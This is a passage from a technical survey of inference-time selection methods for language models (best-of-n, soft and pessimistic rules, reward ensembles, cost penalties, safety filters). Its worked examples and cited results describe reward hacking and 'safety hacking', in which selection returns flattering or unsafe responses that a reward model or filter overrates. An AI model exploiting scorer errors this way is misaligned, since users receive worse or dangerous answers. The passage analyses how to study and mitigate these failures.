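FaRMA scored about the same as CARDS, given standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19, and was three to four times as fast. CARDS might have scored higher with a stricter target, but would have taken longer. CARDS also produced much less varied dialogue. Ten replies to the same prompt had an average word-overlap score of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for plain sampling and 0.24 for FaRMA. The comparison omits best-of-n, so it does not show whether FaRMA would have closed the gap that PARGS left on dialogue.

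Choosing among blocks of tokens instead of single tokens reduces the scorer's computation but increases the language model's. With K candidates per block of M tokens, the language model writes K tokens for each one it keeps, and the scorer runs K/M times per kept token. For 6 candidates and blocks of 32 tokens, that is 6 tokens written and about 0.2 scorer calls per kept token. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) uses blocks because its method has a separate prefix scorer for each of several goals and would otherwise have to run all of them on every candidate token.

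Larger blocks also give the scorer more text to score. When Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size for helpfulness and harmlessness, larger blocks generally gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence. They stopped at 32 tokens because longer blocks would have lost the efficiency advantage over best-of-n. Larger blocks also leave fewer choices per response, so the program needs more candidates per block to steer as strongly.

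## What happens to an imperfect score as candidates multiply

Drawing more candidates lets a program choose responses with higher scores, but responses that the scorer overrates are also concentrated among the high scores. How much harm this does depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes, as two calculations illustrate.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the score and the true quality of a prompt's responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A response that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρs standard deviations above average. Best-of-n therefore improves expected quality by ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, in standard deviations of quality. That maximum is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. A lower ρ makes the gain smaller, but adding candidates never reduces the gain as long as ρ is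 positive.

If the highest-scoring 1% of the reference model's responses are all bad, best-of-n returns one of them 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256.

In a hypothetical comparison, scorer A has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and no overrated responses. Scorer B has a correlation of 0.8 on 99% of responses, but it gives its highest scores to the other 1%, whose true quality is one standard deviation below average. The table shows the expected true quality of the selected response, in standard deviations above the reference model's average.

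| Candidates | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.41 | −0.75 |

Scorer A orders about 67% of random pairs correctly and scorer B about 78%, so B would score higher on a benchmark based on pairs. B selects better responses than A at n = 4 and n = 16, but much worse ones at n = 64. Errors like B's could arise when a reward model gives higher scores to longer or more flattering responses.

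### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected responses with a small reward model and measured the quality of the selected responses with the large one.

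The true reward first rose with n and later fell. The curves fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where KL is log n − (n−1)/n, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

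This decline is slower than scorer B's. If both curves peak at n = 16, the formula keeps 90% of the peak gain at n = 64, while scorer B keeps about half. The formula's gain reaches zero at about n = 4,200, and scorer B's at about n = 110.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true reward. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also proved that independent normal errors cannot make the true reward fall, which agrees with the calculation for correlated normal scores, so the declines they measured must come from some other kind of error.

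They found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which each response's true reward is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the gain:

- A method with a KL divergence of at most K can gain at most σ√(2K). For n = 64 this is 2.52σ, close to the 2.34σ that best-of-64 achieves with a perfect score.
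- A training set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. Choosing any other response is a blind guess, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data contain no further information for selection to use. Since K grows like log n, the largest useful n increases with the amount of data. But the limit on the gain rises very slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 24%.

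In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller ones as scorers, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This fit is stronger evidence for the formula than for the theoretical model behind it, because real reward models also generalize to responses similar to those in their training data.

Most other theoretical work takes the scorer's accuracy as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, instead ask when preference data are enough to learn a usable scorer. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that this is possible exactly when there is a limit to how many response pairs the candidate reward functions can order in every possible combination.

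### Squared error and coverage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's accuracy by its mean squared error on responses from the reference model:

ε² = the average, over responses drawn from p, of (score − true reward)².

One way to judge a selection method is to compare it with a better distribution π*, such as one that produces only good responses. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y|x)/p(y|x) over responses drawn from π*, where p is the reference model. If π* draws at random from the best 5% of the reference model's responses, each of them is 20 times as probable under π* as under p, so C = 20.

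These two quantities limit every selection method, however much compute it uses. For any method, there are cases in which its expected true reward falls short of π*'s by at least ¼√(C·ε²). Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is wrong by 1 on 1% of responses and exact on the rest. Then ε² = 0.01, and with C = 20 the shortfall in those cases is at least about 0.11.

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Leaving out constant factors, its shortfall for rewards between 0 and 1 is at most

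C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The term with n in the denominator accounts for the risk that the pool contains no response as good as π*'s, and it shrinks as n grows. The square-root term accounts for the loss from the scorer's errors. It grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as probable as it was under the reference model. The average squared probability ratio is therefore at most n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on the selected response is at most √(n·ε²).

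Errors on the top-scoring 1/n of responses nearly reach that limit. An error of 1 on the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 responses gives a mean squared error of only 0.0001. Best-of-16 returns such a response 0.16% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

Tuning n only partly solves the problem. At the best n, the guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, these factors are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n does this badly at every n.

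Best-of-n does much better when π* never raises any response's probability by a very large factor. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers meet this condition if the model is right reasonably often and π* raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to the best possible method.

These guarantees show how the shortfall depends on n, C and ε, but they are too loose for choosing n. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 20, the best-of-n formula gives more than 1 at every n, although the shortfall can never exceed 1.

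### A pessimistic selection rule

Best-of-n uses the single number n to control both how widely it searches and how strongly it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL divergence in the usual objective with the chi-squared divergence, which is half of the average squared probability ratio minus 1. The penalty thus directly limits the quantity that magnifies the scorer's errors. The solution gives each response its reference probability multiplied by a weight:

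weight = max(0, (score − τ)/λ).

The program works in three steps:

1. It draws n candidates and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold τ at which the candidates' average weight is 1.
3. It goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or an ordinary draw if it accepts none.

For the four ibuprofen answers with λ = 0.25, the pessimistic rule's threshold is 1.05. The dangerous answer B and the evasive answer A get no weight, while the accurate answer C gets 35% and the flattering answer D gets 65%. Soft best-of-n at the same λ chose D 76% of the time. The pessimistic rule is less sensitive to the gap between the top two scores, but it still wrongly gives more weight to D than to C.

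The weight increases linearly with the score, while in soft best-of-n it increases exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is about 10, while in soft best-of-n the highest weight can be up to 22,000 times the lowest. The maximum weight does not depend on n, so a larger pool cannot keep increasing the share of overrated responses. With the right λ, the shortfall stays within a constant factor of the unavoidable shortfall once n is large enough. Choosing that λ exactly requires knowing ε and C, so in practice a developer has to tune it.

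Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a small model, Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models and 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
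| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n chose worse GSM8K answers than sampling without selection, and the pessimistic rule prevented this loss. Most other differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-n is already nearly optimal in that case. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because they tuned λ but kept n fixed at 8,192.

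The choice of reward model mattered more than the selection rule. On GSM8K, replacing the weakest reward model with ArmoRM improved best-of-n by 18.7 points, while keeping the weakest model and switching to the pessimistic rule improved the result by 6.5 points.

### Finding the turning point

A developer who keeps ordinary best-of-n needs to know where the true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

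The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses in the bottom half of the scores are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. Best-of-n returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 4, 5% at n = 50 and almost always at n = 10,000, so there are two turning points. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, for example if it rises and then falls. This pattern is plausible for an overoptimised reward model, but a developer would have to check for it.

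Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards, which could come from an expensive judge. It converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and setting the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to n to zero gives

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16, that is the 94th percentile. Increasing n moves probability from responses below this point to responses above it, and the peak comes where the quality lost equals the quality gained. A standard root-finding method then solves for n. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that the score and the true reward have zero covariance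 among the selected responses.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, deliberately corrupting the scores of the top responses. When they corrupted only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these models, the true reward fell from the start as n grew, in which case it is best not to select at all.

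### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n because they measure success by the true win rate and the scorer's error by the share of misordered pairs, ε_pw. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Much of the difference comes from measuring success by win rate instead of expected reward. In the cases where best-of-n does badly on expected reward, it misses a few rare responses with very high true rewards. Missing them barely lowers the win rate, because a much better response counts as one win, the same as a slightly better one.

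Their guarantee again has one part that grows with n and one that shrinks. The growing part is the loss from misordered pairs, which is at most about n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw). The shrinking part is the total amount by which the probabilities π* gives to responses exceed M times their reference probabilities, where M is slightly smaller than n. If π* chooses at random among the best 1% of responses, this excess is zero once M reaches 100.

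This result does not explain why best-of-n works with today's reward models. In one earlier experiment, reward models misordered at least a third of the pairs written by the model they were scoring. With ε_pw = 0.34 and no constant factor, the penalty for misordered pairs exceeds 1 at n = 3, which is more than a win rate can fall. Keeping that penalty below 0.1 at n = 16 would require ordering about 99.9% of pairs correctly.

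Reward hacking can still happen under this measure if n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n candidates and choosing at random among the top n/M. With 640 candidates and M = 64, the program picks one of the top ten. No response then becomes more than about M times as probable as under the reference model, however large n is. In the example with 1% overrated responses, M = 16 means choosing from the top 6.25%, of which 16% are overrated. Ordinary best-of-16 returns an overrated response 15% of the time, so the rule behaves mostly like best-of-M while using more candidates. It protects a developer who sets n too high, but M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

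They also show that the chi-squared rule can do far worse than their own rule on win rate, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

### Adapting to the distribution of scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of pessimism differs between prompts. It scales scores to between 0 and 1 and describes the top of the distribution with a number κ, where the share of responses within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The share within 0.1 of the maximum is therefore about 1% at κ = 0.5 and 32% at κ = 2. The paper calls the case with many near-maximum scores a heavy tail, though the term usually refers to rare but extreme values.

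When high scores are rare, their analysis favours the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, because a gentler rule would seldom choose the few responses that stand out. When high scores are common, exponential weights add less reward and more exposure to errors, so linear weights are better. Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the highest √n scores and then uses the weight

[1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α−1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

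where κ₀ is a setting that they fix at the median κ across prompts. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight, and at α = 2 it is linear. At λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2. The linear version here lacks the threshold τ of Huang and colleagues' algorithm, so mediocre candidates keep a substantial chance of selection.

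The experiments used models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, with up to 1,024 candidates. As candidates were added, accuracy generally rose and then fell with ordinary and soft best-of-n, and it stopped improving early with the fixed pessimistic rule. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and didn't decline later as ordinary and soft best-of-n did. Results were similar on general requests, where another reward model's score served as the true reward.

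A drawback is that κ describes the distribution of scores, not the scorer's errors. Squaring every response's distance from the maximum score would double κ and make the method more pessimistic, even though the order of the responses and the scorer's reliability would stay the same. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. With 16 candidates, it depends mainly on the top four scores.

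### Smoothing and worst-case error

Aminian and colleagues study when soft best-of-n is safer than ordinary best-of-n. They convert both the scores and the true rewards to percentiles among the reference model's responses, so a scorer that gets the order right has no error. They then measure error in a way that depends on the temperature λ:

ε_λ = λ · log(the average of exp[(true reward − score)²/λ]).

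This measure gives rare, large errors more weight as the temperature λ falls and selection gets stronger. At high temperatures it is the mean squared error, and as λ approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error on any response. Suppose again that a scorer is wrong by 1 on 1% of responses and otherwise exact. The measure is then 0.01 at very high temperatures, 0.017 at λ = 1, 0.18 at λ = 0.2, 0.54 at λ = 0.1 and 1 in the limit as λ approaches zero, which corresponds to ordinary best-of-n.

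The bound for soft best-of-n has one term for the scorer's error and another, proportional to the temperature λ, for selecting less strongly. A moderate temperature gives a better bound than ordinary best-of-n when it reduces the error term by more than the second term adds. If the scorer makes no errors, ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

Their bound for ordinary best-of-n does not grow with n, unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, but this does not mean that large pools are safe. The bound multiplies the square root of the worst-case error by a factor that is large when top responses are rare. If the best responses and the highest-scoring ones each make up 1% of the reference model's output, the factor is 20. The bound is then below 1, and therefore informative, only if every response's percentile is off by less than 5 points.

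In an experiment on harmful prompts, a language model with 1 billion parameters generated up to 256 candidates, and a judge rated the selected response for harmlessness. With a strong reward model, scores rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n. Smoothing reduced this decline, but scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 with or without it.

### Choosing a scorer and the number of candidates

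The four recent analyses disagree about best-of-n mainly because they define error and success differently.

| Analysis | Measure of scorer error | Measure of success | When best-of-n does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mean squared error | Expected true reward | Right-or-wrong answers, tuned n |
| Sriraman and Block | Share of misordered pairs | Win rate | Tuned n |
| Hsu and colleagues | Mean squared error | Expected true reward | High scores are rare |
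| Aminian and colleagues | From average to worst-case error, depending on temperature | Expected percentile of true quality | Small worst-case error |

For problems with right-or-wrong answers, a developer loses little by using best-of-n with a moderate n, and a better scorer helps more than a more elaborate selection rule. For chat responses that people compare in pairs, only the order of the scores matters, so best-of-n is again a reasonable choice. The pessimistic rule is best justified when the size of the true reward matters, as with a program's running time, and the score estimates that size. If the scorer may make rare but severe errors, soft best-of-n or a smaller n limits the damage.

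Each of these rules has a setting that depends on the scorer's errors, so a developer needs some true rewards to choose it. The best responses to collect them for are the ones the scorer selects. In the example with 1% overrated responses, a random sample of 100 responses would contain one overrated response on average, and none 37% of the time. Of the best-of-64 winners for 100 different prompts, about 47 would be overrated.

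## Combining likelihood, rewards and safety scores

A program can limit the damage from one score's errors by adding a second score that makes different errors. In the ibuprofen example, the reward model overrates the flattering answer D, but D also has the lowest mean log-likelihood. Suppose the program selects the candidate with the highest value of

reward + w · mean log-likelihood,

where w is the weight of the second score.

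| Candidate | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "ask your doctor" | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| B: fluent, wrong reassurance | 0.35 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| C: accurate, with the right warning | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| D: long and flattering | 1.15 | −0.5 | −2.7 |

D wins when w is below 1, C wins between 1 and about 2.7, and the dangerous answer B wins above that. Neither score selects the best answer alone, and the combination does so only when w is in the middle range. With total log-likelihood, that range is about 0.0026 to 0.029, because totals differ between candidates far more than means do. Above 0.1, "ask your doctor" wins. The right weight for one pair of scores therefore can't be used to predict the right weight for another.

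### Fitting weights to known answers

Wang and colleagues give a general form for such combinations in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. Adding a multiple of log p to the reward in the KL-regularised objective changes the tilted distribution to one proportional to p^α · exp(βr), where α sharpens the reference model and β sets the strength of the reward. With m scores, the distribution becomes

π(y|x) ∝ exp(ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ωₘsₘ),

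where each s is either a language model's log-likelihood or a reward model's score, and each ω is its weight. The power distribution is the case with one language model and no reward.

To approximate this distribution, a program draws n candidates from the first model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(ω₁s₁ + … + ωₘsₘ − s₁). It subtracts s₁ because drawing from the first model already weights candidates by their likelihood under that model. A simpler version returns the candidate with the highest combined score.

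Fitting the weights requires prompts for which the true reward is known. For any set of weights, the program can calculate the average true reward that the random choice would achieve on those prompts. It starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises this average. A weight can become negative, so that a high value of that score counts against a candidate.

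The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered with a single letter, so the researchers could compute the combined distribution exactly. They paired the model with an artificial reward that favoured the correct answer at a rate they controlled. Sampling from the reference model alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most probable letter gave 66.1%. Following the reward alone was exactly as accurate as the reward itself, so it did very badly when the reward was poor.

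The combination generally did better than either source alone when its weights were fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. The weight on the model's likelihood was close to zero when the reward was highly accurate and larger when the reward was only moderately accurate. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the accuracy of guessing, its weight became negative, because a reward that is usually wrong helps to rule answers out. Real reward models are harder to combine with a language model, since both may make the same mistakes.

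The second experiment used GSM8K's grade-school problems and no reward model. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 candidates per problem, and each candidate had four scores, its mean log-likelihood under each model. The table shows accuracy averaged over different numbers of candidates. The third column uses the best single model's likelihood or the plain sum of all four, whichever did better.

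| Model writing the candidates | One sample | Best simple score | Fitted weights | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini | Weight on the writer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 33.9 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 35.0 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

For the two weakest writers, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, and almost none to the writer's own likelihood. Most of the gain came from choosing a good scorer. Fitting the weights added only 1.4 to 3.4 points over the best simple score for the three weaker writers, and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini. A single sample from Phi-3.5-mini is right more often than the best selection from any of the other three, so a developer with access to it would do better to use it to write the answers.

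The researchers again fitted the weights on 200 problems. This takes little work for arithmetic, because a program can check every candidate for a problem against one reference answer. For advice or essays, 200 prompts with 200 candidates each could require 40,000 judgments. Wang and colleagues list safety among the goals they have not yet tested.

### Staying close to typical responses

A second score can also favour responses close to what the reference model usually writes. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues add a weighted minimum Bayes risk score to each candidate's reward. The minimum Bayes risk score is the candidate's average similarity to all the candidates. A response that gets a high reward because of an error in the reward model is often unlike the other candidates, so it gains less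 from this term.

This goes wrong when the typical response is bad. In the earlier example with three wrong reassurances and one correct warning, the most typical reassurance has an average similarity of 0.70 and the warning 0.425, counting each response's similarity to itself. If the reward model scores the reassurances 0.6 and the warning 1.4, the warning is chosen only if the weight on similarity is below about 2.9.

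The more obvious choice, the usual penalty on KL divergence, amounts to adding a multiple of total log-likelihood, because a rule that always returns one response y has a KL divergence of −log p(y|x) from the reference model. This favours short responses and treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs. Jinnai and colleagues measured how far each response lay from the centre of the candidates in a space that represents meaning. This distance correlated strongly with the similarity score (−0.57 to −0.85) but hardly at all with log-likelihood (at most 0.10).

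*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with plain best-of-n, using 128 candidates per prompt. It also tested a simple penalty on short responses, equal to a weight divided by the number of tokens. A method won on a prompt if a stronger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored its selected response higher than the one plain best-of-n selected, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows win rates for some of the 15 combinations of reward model and task, ordered by how well the selecting reward model's ranking agreed with Eurus's.

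| Reward model and task | Rank correlation with Eurus | With similarity | With total log-likelihood | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 62.2% | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 57.1% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| OASST, harmlessness | 0.37 | 52.1% | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| SHP-Large, helpfulness | 0.38 | 52.4% | 19.9% | 49.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

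Similarity helped most where the reward model was nearly useless. With SHP-Large on harmlessness, a randomly chosen candidate beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time, and selecting by similarity alone beat it 57.4% of the time. With a good reward model, similarity added nothing. The length penalty did about as well as similarity overall and doesn't require comparing candidates, though some of its success may come from Eurus scoring longer answers higher.

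Total log-likelihood never won more than half of the comparisons. When Ichihara and colleagues tuned its weight on separate prompts, the best value was always 0.0001, the smallest they tried. Even that weight may be too large, because the log-likelihoods of responses to one prompt can differ by thousands.

Ichihara and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the KL penalty. They show that a randomised version of the rule maximises the worst-case reward if the reward model's errors stay within a certain set. This version still lost to plain best-of-n in all 15 comparisons, with win rates from 1.4% to 42.3%. They suggest that the real errors may have fallen outside the set.

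These methods also need a tuned weight, but fitting one weight takes less data than fitting several. Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten prompts with known true rewards were enough to choose a weight with which their method beat plain best-of-n.

### Ensembles of reward models

Using several reward models can also reduce the effect of any one model's errors. The program can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models' scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this approach.

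Suppose three reward models score the accurate answer C at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, and the flattering answer D at 1.7, 1.9 and 0.8. Averaging the scores favours D, by 1.47 to 1.40, because two of the models overrate it. Using the lowest score for each answer favours C, by 1.3 to 0.8, because the third model gives D a low score. But with this rule, a single mistakenly low score can cause a good answer to be rejected, and no rule for combining the scores helps if all three models overrate flattery.

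Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found this limit in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and they worked better when their members differed in pre-training seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. Some kinds of reward hacking remained in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones.

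Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared error costs. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The same factor appears in Wang and colleagues' analysis of combined models. If each of four models is right on 70% of two-option questions and their log-odds are normally distributed, combining them gives 85% accuracy when their errors are independent and 75% when the correlation is 0.5. Adding more models with that correlation cannot raise accuracy above 77%.

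More candidates can cancel the benefit. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than normal errors with the same variance, the average amount by which an ensemble overrates its selected response is at most

√(2v log n),

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error and n is the number of candidates. This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, which cannot affect the selection. Measured in standard deviations of one judge's error, the bound is 2.35 for a single judge with 16 candidates. For five judges with a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.58 with 256 candidates, so the larger pool more than uses up the protection that the extra judges provide.

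An error that all the judges share does not show up as disagreement among them. If every judge gives D an extra 0.5 for flattery, their scores are the same as if D were 0.5 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Doing so requires comparing the scores with outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or program tests. That evidence has its own errors, which look like a shared error of the judges, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent sources and keeping only the pattern of error that both reveal.

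Another obstacle is that training a good reward model takes about as many resources as training the language model it starts from, so organisations typically have only one for each domain (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need fewer resources, whose members may share one network and differ only in their final scoring layers or in small added matrices. In the research it cites, ensembles with separate added matrices resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate final layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since members that share more are more likely to make the same mistakes.

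### A budget for harm

A single reward hides how much helpfulness a program gives up for safety. Many developers therefore train one model to score helpfulness and another, a cost model, to score harm. *LARA*, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, selects by

r(x,y) − w · c(x,y),

where c is the cost. The developer chooses a limit for the average cost, and a calibration step finds the w that meets it.

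Suppose a cost model scores the ibuprofen answers A, B, C and D at −2, 3, −1 and 0.5, where lower scores mean less harm. The flattering answer D wins when w is below 0.2, and the accurate answer C wins between 0.2 and 2.4. Above 2.4 the evasive answer A wins, so too much weight on safety selects answers that are harmless but useless.

Calibration starts from the tilted distribution for the combined score. The average cost under this distribution never rises as w increases, so bisection can find the right w. If the average cost is already below the limit at w = 0, no penalty is needed. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They didn't need to have the responses labeled, because they assumed the reward and cost models were correct. The table shows the results for best-of-20 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

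| Limit on average cost | Weight w | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The weight rises steeply near −4.5 because the reference model rarely produces responses less harmful than that. At that point, the program selects responses almost entirely for low harm. The limit applies only to the average, so many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones.

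The benefit depended on which models graded the responses. Separate reward and cost models rated the responses from unpenalised best-of-n as very harmful, and by their scores the calibrated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. GPT-4o-mini graded the same responses from 1 to 10, and its scores hardly changed with w.

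Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the way GPT-4o-mini grades. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. It may therefore be grading general quality in both cases, which would cause it to miss a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. But the reward and cost models used for grading come from the same research group as BeaverTails, the dataset used to train the selecting models, so they may share some of the selecting models' errors. We would need human ratings to settle which grader is right.

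The calibration is strictly valid only for complete responses. It is a rule of thumb for token-by-token steering, where the results depended heavily on how each method scored unfinished text. A trained prefix scorer did better than methods that apply an ordinary reward model to prefixes.

### When selection favours the safety filter's mistakes

A program can reject every response that fails a safety filter and return the remaining one with the highest reward, instead of subtracting a cost. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the filter sometimes passes unsafe responses. They use "safety hacking" to mean selecting an unsafe response that passes the filter. This is a statistical effect that can occur without any attempt by the language model to evade the filter.

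In their simplest simulation, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass by mistake, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones that pass have 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1 on the unsafe ones. Among responses that pass, a score above 1.6 is about 65 times as likely to belong to an unsafe response as to a safe one. Choosing the highest-scoring response that passed gave an unsafe response 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192, although the filter's error rate stayed the same. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the share of unsafe responses near 2.3%.

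The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with one of two reward models. They used a separate classifier to label responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Beaver reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, 1 candidate | 9.1% | 9.1% |
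| Unsafe, 256 candidates | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| of which no safe response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| of which an unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The candidates and the filter were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Drawing more candidates made the output less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. A developer therefore has to test a safety filter together with the reward model that ranks the candidates it passes, because the filter's error rate alone doesn't determine how safe the output is.

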